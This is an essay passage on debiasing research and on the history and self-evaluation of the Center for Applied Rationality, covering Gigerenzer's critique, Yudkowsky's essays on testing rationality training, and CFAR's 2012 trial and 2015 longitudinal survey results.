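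Transfer was the best studied of the missing outcomes. Milkman and colleagues describe experiments from 2004 and 2008 on analogical reasoning, or seeing that two different situations have the same structure. The researchers gave people several seemingly unrelated tasks and encouraged them to work out what the tasks had in common. Those people then did better on a different task that depended on the same principle. The details of an example often distract learners from the principle, and comparing several examples seems to help. This is evidence that learning transfers between puzzles, but not that it transfers from a classroom to a job.

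Kenyon and Beaulac point out that long classroom studies are hard to carry out rigorously and to interpret, so teachers have to rely mainly on laboratory experiments. Over several years, some students leave and the rest take other courses that also affect how they reason. Research on group decisions was also scarce. Only two of the 100 experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed dealt with groups, although committees make many of the most important decisions in companies and governments.

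### Explanations for the shortage

One likely reason is that demonstrating a bias takes less work than correcting it. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) contrasts two kinds of experiment that Amos Tversky ran. As a doctoral student, Tversky tested 24 people one at a time, giving each 1,000 trials on a box with a random device, which took about an hour per person. After he joined Kahneman, he used short written problems that people could answer anywhere in a few minutes. A study of training needs at least a lesson, a comparison group and a test afterwards, and the lesson may not work.

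Errors also attracted more attention than competence. In 1967 two psychologists reviewed 110 articles and concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians. By 2020 their review had 479 citations, while Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article on biases had more than 15,000. Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and the best-known critic of research on biases, considers this imbalance a bias in itself, though the 1974 article may just have had more interesting ideas. Either way, a young psychologist choosing a topic could see that finding errors was the better way to become known. This incentive probably explains some of the shortage of debiasing studies, but not all of it, since a dependable cure for overconfidence would surely have made a psychologist known too.

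Early pessimism also played a part. In 1986 Ward Edwards and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked whether anything could be done about overconfidence and answered, "Not much." The abstract of *Debiasing Decisions* says the poor results of early training led to a shift towards incentives and changes in how decisions are presented. By 1986, though, the first experiments on considering the opposite had had some success. The pessimists were right that warnings did little, but they had too little evidence to be sure about other methods.

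*Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, popularized choice architecture, the approach of changing the choices instead of the people. It appeared too late to explain why Lilienfeld and colleagues found so little research on debiasing that June, but it helps explain why the gap persisted. Among the experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed, those on choice architecture averaged 2,254 participants, compared with 232 for those on debiasing. Researchers also ran more than a third of the choice architecture experiments in real-world settings, a much larger share than for debiasing. An employer can change the default on a form for every employee at once, without needing an hour of each employee's time for training.

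Kenyon and Beaulac thought critical-thinking courses should make this shift too, by teaching students to set up situations in which bias does less harm. A member of a hiring committee who reads applications without names cannot favour men over women because of their names, even if she never notices that she is biased. Kenyon and Beaulac admitted there was little direct evidence that students could learn to set up such situations.

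Nudging, the alternative to training, may also be weaker than it looked in 2008. According to Gigerenzer, a meta-analysis of 212 studies found that nudging had a small to medium effect, but other researchers found no evidence of a benefit once they had allowed for unsuccessful studies that were never published. He also describes a comparison of 35 countries, 17 of which count everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Those 17 did not have higher rates of actual donation than the others. The default changes how many people are on the register, but families and hospitals decide much of what happens next. Researchers who study nudging can therefore make the same mistake as those who study training, and measure something that is easy to change instead of the result they care about.

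### Did the biases need correcting?

All of this assumes that the biases psychologists have catalogued are real errors. Fischhoff (1985) sorted the objections to such research into three groups in *Prejudices about Bias*. Critics may say that the experiments used bad methods, that psychologists judged people by the wrong standard, or that the errors make little difference to events. Gigerenzer has made objections of all three kinds.

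His complaint about methods also applies to the engineers and lawyers problem. Tversky and Kahneman told participants that the personality sketches came at random from a group with known proportions, but they had made them up. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let people draw the sketches from a real urn, base-rate neglect largely disappeared. A participant who suspects that the experimenter picked a sketch on purpose has less reason to rely on the proportions.

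*How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) makes the argument about standards most clearly. Psychologists usually test for overconfidence by asking people questions such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, then asking how sure they are of each answer, from 50% to 100%. In one experiment with 80 people, average confidence was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were right. After each set of 50 questions, the experimenters also asked people how many they thought they had got right. The average estimate was 52%, almost exactly the true figure. In a second experiment, with 97 people, average confidence was 72% and 56% of the answers were right, while people's estimates of how many they had got right again averaged 52%, slightly too low.

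Gigerenzer's explanation draws on the frequentist school of statistics, which holds that probability describes how often something happens in a long series of cases. To a strict frequentist, the probability that one particular answer is right makes no sense. Someone who says he is 70% sure about Hyderabad therefore breaks no rule of probability, whatever proportion of his answers are correct. Similarly, most of the error in the Linda problem goes away when people are told that there are 100 women like Linda and asked how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

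Gigerenzer studied the practical harm of bias with Hal Arkes, who had proposed the three classes of bias, and Ralph Hertwig. They looked at people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could charge such a person a small fee for each exchange until the person had no money left. The three found more than 100 studies reporting circular preferences, but no evidence that anyone had lost money in this way. They searched over a thousand articles on other supposed biases with the same result.

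If Gigerenzer is right, many of the 1,211 references describe errors that could be fixed by asking a better question or that need no fixing, so a shortage of research on correcting them matters little.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996. They accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", meaning a refusal to say which answers are right, and still held that people's judgement was at fault. They also took him to claim that asking about frequencies makes all the illusions disappear. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied this, saying he had tested models that predict when judgements of frequency are accurate and when they are not. So he too accepts that people make some errors about frequencies.

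The overconfidence experiments are less damaging to Kahneman and Tversky than they first appear. A person whose confidence in 50 answers averages 67% should expect about 33 to be right. The people in the first experiment expected 26. A frequentist can say that the two numbers measure different things, but anyone who places a bet or chooses an operation has to act on a single case. A person who is too sure each time will take risks that he would refuse if he thought about the whole series.

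Other biases do not depend on the meaning of probability. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people were estimating a frequency with a known answer, and an irrelevant number still swayed them. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty weren't estimating probabilities at all when each side favoured the study it agreed with. It can be reasonable to distrust a study that contradicts a well-founded belief, but both sides did so after reading the same evidence. Lilienfeld and colleagues were most concerned about this bias, and Gigerenzer's best examples have little bearing on it.

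The failure to find harm deserves more weight, because people who sell training usually assume that biases do harm. But most of the biases that Gigerenzer names from this search are inconsistencies between a person's choices, which do no harm unless someone exploits them. A doctor who is too sure of a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient without anyone exploiting the mistake. Few researchers had measured real-life outcomes, so few articles could have reported harm even where it existed.

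Gigerenzer's experiments also suggest a remedy, which is to turn a question about a single case into a question about many. A manager who feels 90% sure that a project will finish on time can ask how many of the last ten projects finished on time.

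## Why the Center for Applied Rationality was founded

In 2009, the year Lilienfeld and colleagues published their count of papers, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also complained about debiasing studies, though more about how little effort went into each one than about how few there were. Yudkowsky worked for the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. He also wrote essays for LessWrong, a website for people who wanted to reason better. In a series later collected as *The Craft and the Community*, he asked whether people can learn rationality and how anyone could be sure that the teaching had worked. CFAR's founders took up both questions three years later.

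### A skill that people could train

Yudkowsky had expected people who studied reasoning to become visibly more capable than everyone else. In *A Sense That More Is Possible* (2009), he conceded that most self-described rationalists seemed like ordinary people with one more hobby, though perhaps a little more intelligent than average. He thought this was because they had trained less systematically in reasoning than a first-degree black belt has in fighting, and each had worked out the skill more or less alone. Martial arts schools existed because people who wanted to fight better had shared and practised techniques, and could tell from contests which ones worked.

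He wrote that psychologists occasionally tested remedies for particular biases, but typically had students practise for an hour and tested them two weeks later. He wanted someone to put half the applicants through one version of a three-month summer programme and half through another, then survey them all five years later. His description of typical studies fits Fong and Nisbett's work on the law of large numbers. It fits the work of Lehman and colleagues less well, because they followed students through two years of graduate school, though without random assignment. The study he wanted resembles one Lilienfeld had imagined for schoolchildren in 2007.

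The comparison with martial arts depends on there being a general skill to train. A boxer practises a limited set of movements for one kind of contest, while a student of rationality hopes to reason better about careers, illnesses and politics. The Michigan experiments had found that after only two weeks, lessons carried over less well to new subjects. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that nobody had tried training people for long enough, which was a reason to run the experiment but wasn't evidence that it would succeed.

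### Schools that nobody can test

Yudkowsky thought the greatest obstacle was the difficulty of telling good training from bad. In *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* (2009), he used psychotherapy as a warning, drawing on the psychologist Robyn Dawes's book *House of Cards*. Dawes reported that patients who saw a therapist recovered faster than people who did nothing, but that no school of therapy did detectably better than another and therapists did not improve with experience. Patients apparently gained as much from spending the same time with a college professor from another field.

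The number of schools of therapy still kept growing. Yudkowsky's explanation was that when nobody can test techniques, therapists become famous by founding their own schools rather than by discovering better techniques, helped by charisma and good stories about why their methods should work. Such stories can also persist despite evidence against them. Therapists kept using ink blots after hundreds of experiments had failed to show that patients' descriptions of the blots reveal their psychological state.

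Yudkowsky overstated his case when he wrote that psychotherapy had no experimental evidence behind it at all, since he had just reported that patients did better than untreated people. Evidence was lacking only for the idea that the therapist's theory or training made the difference. He also acknowledged that Dawes's material was old and that he had heard of better results for cognitive behavioural therapy.

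Even the weaker version is a problem for anyone who opens a school of rationality. Participants might benefit only from spending several days discussing their problems with attentive people, in which case a workshop on almost any subject would help them as much. To rule this out, a trial would need a comparison group that got the same company and attention but wasn't taught the techniques.

### Reputation, experiments and organisations

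In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguished tests by what people can safely use them for, and he did not think they all had to meet the same standard.

The least demanding kind of test checks whether a teacher's reputation is deserved. A martial arts master who sometimes fights masters of other schools, and does not lose too often, is clearly not a fraud. Masters who never fight outsiders can come to believe that they have magical powers. Teachers of rationality could test themselves similarly by entering a public forecasting contest. Winning would show that a teacher can forecast, but not which of his methods helped or whether he can teach them.

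Researchers need an experimental test for that. They might randomly assign 100 people to learn method A and another 100 to learn method B, then give everyone the same measure. The measure can be crude. One person's answer to "how good do you feel, from 1 to 10?" may depend on what they had for lunch, but such effects largely cancel out in the average of a hundred answers. According to Yudkowsky, the science of happiness more or less began when psychologists found that answers to this simple question agreed well with other measures.

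An organisation that hires, promotes or certifies individuals needs a stricter test, one that is accurate for each person and hard to cheat. If a company promoted employees for reporting that they were happy, all its employees would soon report a 10. Yudkowsky's other example is a hedge fund that earns 20% a year. Its managers may be skilled, or they may be selling other investors insurance against a fall in the market, which brings in money every year until the market falls. The bias blind spot questionnaire would also fail this standard, because it is as easy to game as the happiness rating.

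Yudkowsky had no measure to propose for any of the three levels. He ended the essay by asking readers for ideas, including stupid ones.

### Muehlhauser's more hopeful surveys

Luke Muehlhauser, who taught at the Singularity Institute's first camps, had the impression that regular readers of LessWrong were vastly more rational than the average person, but he recognised that the site might simply attract such people. In *Is Rationality Teachable?* (2011), he therefore looked at published psychology studies, including the Michigan work on statistics and cost-benefit reasoning and the experiments on listing reasons against one's answers.

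He also cited work from outside those groups. A 1979 study by Paul Schoemaker found that students who had taken a statistics course gave more consistent answers about gambles, while students who had not were more likely to bid more money than they could win. Peter Sedlmeier had improved people's reasoning by teaching them to translate probabilities into frequencies, a step that follows from Gigerenzer's experiments. Muehlhauser also reported that warnings could reduce several biases, including hindsight bias, but hardly reduced anchoring. This conflicts with Fischhoff's 1982 review, in which warnings had mostly failed.

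Muehlhauser concluded that many attempts to teach rationality had failed, but he was hopeful. One reader was less impressed by the telephone survey about sport. Baseball fans hear about statistics all the time, so a question about baseball may remind them of a statistics course when a question about marriage or work would not.

A second survey followed in September 2011 and added methods against the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Every day, students in one experiment imagined themselves carrying out each step of a project, and 41% of them finished on time, compared with 14% of a control group. Ten years later, Muehlhauser added a note that some of the studies he had cited might be unsound because many psychology findings had since failed to replicate, though he still believed the main ideas.

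Muehlhauser's optimism is compatible with the complaint about scarcity. The debiasing part of the first survey cites thirteen works, published between 1980 and 2010, and two of them are the disappointing studies of anchoring. He was not attempting a complete search, but he wanted to give an encouraging picture and had to draw on thirty years of research to find about a dozen studies. From these he could reasonably say that training can change people's answers, but none was the long comparison of two programmes that Yudkowsky had asked for.

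### From summer camps to a new organisation

By then the Singularity Institute had started to teach. Its announcement *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) offered ten weeks of training from June to mid-August, with free room, board and airfare. Participants would meditate, exercise together and learn to draw, to notice details they usually missed. To build social courage, they would practise making requests they knew others would refuse. The organisers promised to give different participants different exercises, compare the results and so "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training". One reader calculated that a programme on the army model would take 660 hours and advised trying a single week first. The institute also held a free one-week camp in Berkeley, from 28 May to 4 June.

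Supporters of the institute saw reasons to move this work into a separate organisation. Most people who might want to reason better would never do anything connected with AI, and many doubted that machines would ever become dangerously intelligent. The institute's donors also expected it to spend their money on AI.

In January 2012 Yudkowsky advertised for people to help write a rationality curriculum, offering about $3,000 a month. He compared existing ways of learning rationality to learning baseball by reading essays about it. In the new lessons, people would practise one small skill at a time, as pupils do in algebra. The designers would try each 90-minute unit on a live audience, rewrite it and try it again.

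Galef, a podcaster who became CFAR's first president, recalls hearing in late 2011 that some friends of friends in Berkeley had raised money for a non-profit to improve human rationality. They invited her to found it with them, and CFAR began in early 2012. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, names the other founders in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* as himself, Anna Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute, and Michael Smith, who had a doctorate in mathematics education. Yudkowsky taught at the early camps but was not a CFAR employee.

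The new team held three trial camps that year, which Salamon announced in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012). Two lasted three days and cost $650, and one lasted eight days and cost $1,500, including meals and a bed in a house or retreat centre rented by the Singularity Institute. Each day had five hours of core sessions, mostly exercises. Some covered probability and rough numerical estimates, and others covered body language and clothes. To show that the camps were worthwhile, Salamon quoted a 2011 exit survey in which the median participant's rating of how glad they were to have come was ten out of ten. Such a rating is weak evidence that the training worked, since many of Dawes's psychotherapy patients would presumably have given the same answer.

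In *Center for Applied Rationality*, an appeal on the website of his Harry Potter novel, Yudkowsky also asked for volunteers for CFAR's experiments. He preferred people who knew little about cognitive biases and could reach Berkeley by train on a Saturday. He described friends who were unsure whether to finish their doctorates. They knew about the sunk-cost fallacy but had never practised overcoming it, so they still argued that three years of work would be wasted if they stopped.

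As evidence that practice did help, the appeal cited stories, which it described as anecdotal, of people who had negotiated higher salaries, lost weight or left bad relationships. It reported that randomised tests had begun but had not yet produced results on people's lives.

### Exercises first, measures later

A reader of the January advertisement pointed out that in 2009 Yudkowsky had argued the field first needed a way to test rationality, but he was now hiring people to write exercises. Salamon replied that good measures were lacking and a few people were working on the problem, but that writing exercises did not make it worse. She had once taken a dance class that improved her dancing, although nobody measured her skill. Beginners who tried the unit on sunk costs had started to notice the fallacy in their own lives.

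The reader answered that martial arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could say the same, and that beginners taught to notice signs of intelligent design would get better at noticing those too. Someone else suggested a compromise in which researchers test whether people have learned to spot the sunk-cost fallacy, since it is usually clear whether a decision commits it, and leave open for now whether spotting it helps them.

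This division is sensible and matches the difference between test performance and results in life. But it does not fully answer the reader's objection, because CFAR was selling results in life. The dance class is also a poor comparison, because a dancer who steps on his partner's foot finds out immediately, whereas someone who changes career after a workshop never learns how the old career would have turned out.

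CFAR also had difficulty with Yudkowsky's least demanding test. When it asked for donations in 2013, a critic pointed out that self-help instructors, unlike master craftsmen, often have a record only of selling what they teach, not of doing it. He thought CFAR's staff had not yet shown exceptional success at anything else. A defender replied that nobody could have a record in a subject CFAR was still inventing, and that Daniel Kahneman was not available to run CFAR.

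### AI risk and the choice of students

Fear of AI was one reason for teaching people about errors such as the sunk cost fallacy. Engineers usually learn to make things safe from accidents, but the Singularity Institute worried about a machine so powerful that nobody would survive the first serious accident to learn from it. People would have to work out how to make it safe in advance, by argument and with little data. In its December 2013 appeal, CFAR similarly said that the ability it most wanted to teach was forming accurate beliefs when data is limited, when wishful thinking is tempting or when conventional wisdom is wrong. It also wanted people to be good at getting things done and to want to improve the world. Its long-term goal was to create people who would solve important problems, "whatever the important problems turn out to be".

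A more practical motive was to win support for the institute's work. Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent years trying to advance that work in other ways before LessWrong began to succeed, and that people who thought he could raise money for it without "all that rationality stuff" had never tried. Readers who had learned to follow an unfamiliar argument to its conclusion were more likely to take the danger seriously, and some became donors or researchers.

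CFAR did not always put this motive first. The one-week camp in 2011 had "existential risk" (a threat to the survival of humanity) in its title. The 2012 camps dropped the phrase, and conversations about the subject were optional. Galef told io9 in *Why you're probably not as rational as you think you are* (2012) that the modern world presents people with decisions more complex than the brain evolved to handle, and she mentioned new technologies, epidemics and climate change.

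The founders had also changed their minds about whom to teach. Salamon later recalled that they had first thought of reaching hundreds of thousands or even millions of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs that someone with little understanding of the subject could read aloud to a local group. By the 2012 camps, they mostly planned to teach people who would pay, practise and learn easily. In Salamon's words, CFAR focused on "fairly small sets of people who we thought might strongly benefit the world", for instance by working on AI safety.

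Many supporters thought CFAR still aimed to raise the general level of reasoning, and its website mentioned a community of tens of thousands. Salamon has since called its public statements deceptive, because the staff had conflicting aims and avoided contradicting anyone who hoped for one of them. A colleague who worked there from 2017 to 2021 disagreed, writing that he had tried unusually hard to be honest about CFAR's purpose. Salamon also preferred to take money from the people she taught, so that CFAR would be accountable to them. She later saw some irony in this, since donors concerned about AI were paying part of the costs.

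CFAR's choice of students affects what would count as success. A trial could compare the average scores of two groups if the goal was to make an average person less biased. That comparison would be of little use if CFAR hoped that one participant in several hundred would do something of great importance. A few impressive alumni would not prove that the training worked either, because CFAR selected people who seemed likely to achieve a great deal anyway.

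### What CFAR said about earlier research

CFAR does not appear to have said in its early years that psychologists had hardly studied debiasing, and the count of papers comes only from Lilienfeld and colleagues. Galef came closest in the io9 interview, when she said that cognitive scientists had collected "a treasure trove of research" on how people could be more rational, but that nobody had used it to improve people's lives. The appeal for test subjects contains the milder complaint that books on cognitive science may describe what is wrong with readers' thinking but seldom include exercises.

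These complaints are that the research was rarely applied, not that it was scarce, so someone could accept every study in Muehlhauser's surveys and still agree with the complaints. Galef exaggerated, since the Michigan group had taught cost-benefit rules and looked for effects on daily life, and employers had used research on defaults to increase pension saving. Other training groups of the time do not seem to have claimed that the research was scarce either. The Singularity Institute came closest, because its promise to begin a tradition of evidence-based training implied that none existed.

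### Two techniques from the workshops

The first lesson that Yudkowsky and Salamon's team completed was on sunk costs. After a short explanation from an instructor, participants get a booklet of very short stories and work through as many as they can in three minutes. They decide whether each one contains a sunk cost and whether anyone is committing the sunk cost fallacy. In one story, Peggy's son is bored at a baseball game and wants to leave, but she objects that the tickets were expensive.

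Another exercise deals with the wish to have made a good decision. In it, a man has bought a year's supply of a peanut butter he had never tried, and it tastes horrible. He would like to think of himself as a clever shopper, but eating it will not get his money back. Finally, participants pair up and look for sunk costs in their own past and in decisions they will probably face.

Arkes and Blumer had described the sunk cost fallacy, and Larrick and colleagues had reported that people reasoned better after a brief lesson on it. Fong and colleagues had found that people may know a rule but not see where it applies, and the work in pairs addresses this problem. Readers who tried the booklets pointed out a weakness in the stories, which is that Peggy may mean that the game is worth watching because so many people pay to see it. A participant who learns to call every mention of past spending a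 fallacy will accuse people of errors they have not made.

The second technique is reference class forecasting, a remedy for the planning fallacy. In Big Think's *Julia Galef*, Galef called it a widely useful habit taught in CFAR's classes. Suppose a student expects to finish an essay in three days. She first chooses a set of similar tasks, such as her last five essays, and looks up how long each took. If they took five, six, six, seven and nine days, she plans for about six, regardless of how she feels about the new essay, and allows nine if a late essay would be a disaster.

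The method draws on work by Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo on why executives' plans fail, and on the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's studies of large construction projects. They recommend an "outside view", in which the planner looks at how similar projects turned out before considering the details of this one. Choosing the comparison is the difficult step. If the student has written only short essays and this one is a dissertation, her record will mislead her. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a set of past cases that supports it.

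Galef also told io9 about a quicker check. When she caught herself dismissing an argument by a pundit she disliked, she imagined her favourite blogger making it and asked herself whether it would still seem bad. Lord and colleagues had supporters and opponents of the death penalty do something very similar, but asked them to imagine a different result for a study rather than a different speaker. Galef had no experimenter to prompt her, so she had to notice that she was being unfair, which she said was harder in the moment than afterwards.

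## What the Center for Applied Rationality found when it measured its workshops

### The randomised trial of 2012

CFAR ran its most rigorous study in its first year. For some applicants to its summer 2012 workshops, it decided at random who got a place. It surveyed both groups before the workshops and again about a year later, and also surveyed their friends about them. Before the workshops, it interviewed people in the study on intellectual topics and scored their reasoning. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR did not repeat the interviews afterward, and the trial relied on the surveys alone.

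In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, a report on a later and larger survey, CFAR researcher Keys (2015) gave two of the trial's results: significant gains in emotional stability and in general self-efficacy, the belief that one can deal with problems as they come up. He warned that the trial was small and measured many outcomes. Measuring more outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will improve by chance. In a small sample, only a large difference reaches significance, so significant results tend to overstate the real effect.

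Readers could not judge how far this warning applied, because they did not know how many other outcomes had failed to improve. A member of the control group complained that CFAR had never reported the data and said this made him trust the new study less. CFAR replied that it had thought the trial too small to be informative, that not writing it up had been a mistake, and that it would release the numbers soon. It does not appear to have published a fuller account.

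CFAR had said on its website that it was breaking new ground by studying the long-term effects of rationality training in randomised trials. Around the end of 2014, a reader who could find no published trial advised others not to donate. CFAR admitted that the page was out of date and said it would probably randomise admissions again in 2015. A list of its surveys from about a year later includes no such trial.

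### A year after the workshop

CFAR decided against a control group for the larger study. A second trial would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, which Keys considered too expensive. Instead, CFAR surveyed people who came to its four-day workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, about a week beforehand and again about a year afterwards. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 took the second. Their average age was 27.

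Keys reported 24 outcomes, and 13 of them improved significantly. If nothing had changed, we would expect about one to reach significance by chance, so chance is a poor explanation for the 13. The effect sizes below are changes over time, in standard deviations of the first survey's responses.

| Outcome | Change (*d*) | Source of the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | CFAR |
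| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | CFAR |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | CFAR |
| Finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | CFAR |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | CFAR |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Standard scale |
| Motivation while working | 0.24 | CFAR |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Standard scale |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | Standard question |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Standard scale |
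| Satisfaction with romantic life | 0.15 | CFAR |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Standard scale |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | Standard scale |
| Income | 0.05 (not significant) | CFAR |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) | CFAR |

The largest gain was on four questions about how people approach projects. Participants said more often than before that they planned specific tasks, thought ahead about obstacles and finished the project. They did not report significantly more effort to find out how other people had fared with similar projects, which was the question closest to the outside view that Galef had recommended.

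Participants also said they found a technique that worked for them every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They did not hear about new techniques more often, but they tried more of them, and the share that worked rose from 31% to 39%. Satisfaction with romantic life rose mainly because more people had a partner (67%, up from 58%). People with partners were no more satisfied with their romantic lives than people with partners had been a year earlier. The workshop may not have caused the increase in partnership, since many people in their twenties find a partner without attending one.

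Income, one of the few outcomes that hardly depend on how people feel about themselves, did not change. Keys got almost the same result when he left out students. But he had asked about income over the previous twelve months, which for most people was roughly the whole period since the workshop. Someone who used CFAR's techniques to find a better job after nine months would have had little extra income to report. Keys was not sure that working more hours would be better.

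The two gains from the 2012 trial appeared again, at 0.16 for self-efficacy and 0.13 for emotional stability. These effects are among the smallest in the table but are the best supported, because one study randomly assigned participants and the other had a reasonable sample.

### Four tests of bias

The survey also included tests for four biases or errors of reasoning: poor calibration, anchoring, framing effects (preferences that change with the wording of a question) and failure to reason disjunctively, that is, to work through several possibilities in turn. Participants might remember a question they had already seen, so CFAR gave each question to half of them before the workshop and to the other half a year after it.

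On the first three tests, Keys found no significant bias, either among the people tested beforehand or among everyone combined, so the tests could not show an improvement. The participants may still have had these biases. Anchoring, for example, is usually measured by comparing people who see a high number with people who see a low one. Researchers who have already split their sample between two surveys must split it again to make this comparison, and with so few people, only a large difference will be detectable. Some participants may also have read about such questions, since CFAR drew heavily on readers of LessWrong.

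The fourth test was a puzzle that the psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich had used in 2002. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say they cannot tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married.

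Before the workshop, 34% of CFAR's participants got this right, already well above the 14% in the 2002 study. A year after the workshop, 43% got it right. The rise of nine percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = .31), meaning a difference at least this large would occur about three times in ten if the workshop had no effect.

This result is inconclusive because the sample was small. About 122 people answered the puzzle. If half of them did so before the workshop and half afterwards, the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so the data fit anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 26. If the workshop really did raise the share of correct answers by nine points, a study of this size would have less than a 20% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, CFAR would have needed around 450 people in each group, more than three times the number who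 completed the whole study.

The test of the self-ratings was much more sensitive because Keys could compare each person's ratings with their own from a year earlier, which removes most of the differences between people. That is why a change of 0.13 in emotional stability was clearly significant while a change of 0.19 on the puzzle was not. The study could detect small changes only in the self-ratings, so the lack of a significant result on the puzzle doesn't show that the workshop left people's reasoning unchanged.

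The result makes it unlikely that the workshop taught most participants to solve problems of this kind, because a difference that large would have shown up even in this sample. It also leaves CFAR with no positive evidence that its workshops reduced any bias.

### What else could have produced the gains

Nearly all the other outcomes were self-reported. Keys defended these measures, arguing that standard scales have some basis in fact. People who score high on the happiness scale, for instance, also seem happier to their friends. Anyone inclined to give flattering answers would probably do so on both surveys, so the bias would cancel out. Participants might even have flattered themselves more on the first survey, when they were about to meet the people who would read their answers.

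Keys thought the danger was greatest where the workshop had changed participants' idea of the right answer. CFAR taught them to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, so afterwards they knew what a good student would say. He therefore put less trust in those two results, which were the two largest effects in the study. In the table, the five largest gains were all on questions that CFAR wrote, and no standard measure rose by more than 0.24. CFAR's questions may have shown larger gains because they were closer to what it taught, but participants could also more easily give the answers they had been taught.

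Keys pointed out that an untreated control group would not solve this problem, because its members would not have learned which answers CFAR liked. Ratings by friends would have been a better check. CFAR was collecting them from two friends of each participant, before the workshop and a year later, and Keys said he would report them when they were complete.

Attrition was another worry, because people who got little from a workshop may not answer its follow-up survey. Keys calculated that if the 31% who did not reply had not changed at all, every effect would shrink to 69% of its size. The effect of 0.45 would become 0.31, and the gain in conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to 0.17. He thought this assumption too pessimistic, but noted that it was not the worst case, since some of those people may have got worse.

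To estimate the effect of missing replies, Keys combined the outcomes that had improved into a single score and compared people by how early they had replied, since those who answer only after several reminders are probably more like those who never answer. The first tenth to reply had improved by 1.29 standard deviations on this score, far more than the rest. Among people who replied later, the gains were much smaller but nearly level, and by extending the trend to the missing people, Keys estimated an average of 0.51 for the whole group, compared with 0.54 for those who replied. (These standard deviations are of people's changes, so the figures are not comparable with the table.) CFAR also kept reminding people from the last two workshops until 42 of 48 had answered, and their average gain was again 0.54. Missing replies probably inflated the results only a little.

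Keys also considered whether participants would have improved without the workshop. He cited research showing that happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion do not generally rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. Because people who pay for a rationality workshop may be unusually keen on improving themselves, he checked whether the older participants had arrived with better scores than the younger ones. On the whole they had not. Finally, he compared people who took the second survey after six months with those who took it after eighteen. Steady growth would have produced larger gains in the eighteen-month group, but its gains were not larger.

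The last argument counts against steady growth as an explanation, but not against a quick recovery. If people signed up because they felt stuck, and felt better within six months as people usually do, the gains would be the same at six months and at eighteen. Keys replied that many participants had signed up months ahead and so had time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, to rate whether people tended to arrive at a low point in their lives (−10) or a high one (10). The five who replied gave an average of 0.4, and all stressed that they were guessing. Their answers are very weak evidence on the most serious objection to the study, and a quick recovery would produce the same drop in feeling stuck that the study found.

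Readers suggested cheaper alternatives to a trial, such as surveying newsletter subscribers or people who had wanted to come but had a scheduling conflict. CFAR had considered using newsletter subscribers or LessWrong readers and decided against it. A reader also advised CFAR to publish its planned analyses in advance, so that nobody would suspect it of choosing the measures that came out well. CFAR had dropped seven questions and added one during the study, and Keys did not report the results for those eight.

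Even a perfect comparison group of people who stayed at home would not have separated the effect of the lessons from the effect of the rest of the workshop. Keys deliberately counted every way a workshop might change someone's life, including making a new friend or coming to see oneself as the kind of person who attends workshops. That is reasonable for a donor who only wants to know whether workshops help, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's old worry about psychotherapy, that people may benefit from the attention and not from the method. One reader later proposed comparing CFAR's participants with people who spend a weekend at another gathering of rationalists.

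### The argument over a standard measure

After 2015, CFAR changed how it evaluated itself. In May 2016 it surveyed its alumni about what they were doing. Its staff used the answers to judge whether each person was now on a path likely to do a lot of good, whether that path was much better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR counted anyone who met all three conditions as having an "increase in expected impact", and 18% of those surveyed did. In its impact report, CFAR (2017) acknowledged that it was hard to guess what alumni would have done without CFAR.

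The new measure suited an organisation that hoped a few of its students would do something important, but it was a poor measure of teaching, because CFAR had picked promising people to begin with and its own staff decided how much credit CFAR deserved.

A LessWrong post, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, made a related complaint. CFAR's measure required people to recall their lives before the workshop and construct a story about what it had changed, and nobody could compare the results with other programmes because only CFAR used the measure. The post proposed giving participants two established tests before and after each workshop: the Big Five personality questionnaire and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. It argued that if the workshops greatly changed how people thought, their results on such tests should change too.

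Keys replied that the 2015 study had used the Big Five, which the critic had not known. The critic then asked why CFAR had stopped reporting it. Keys said that CFAR still collected these measures but analysed them in large batches, and that the 2017 report had dealt only with alumni's effect on the world. He thought standard scales were useful for checking that the workshop was doing something, but of little use for improving it, because results arrived months later, one workshop was too small to separate a real change from noise, and the scales could not be used to compare a new version of a particular class with the old one. He also said that a rise in conscientiousness did not necessarily mean that CFAR should keep whatever had caused it.

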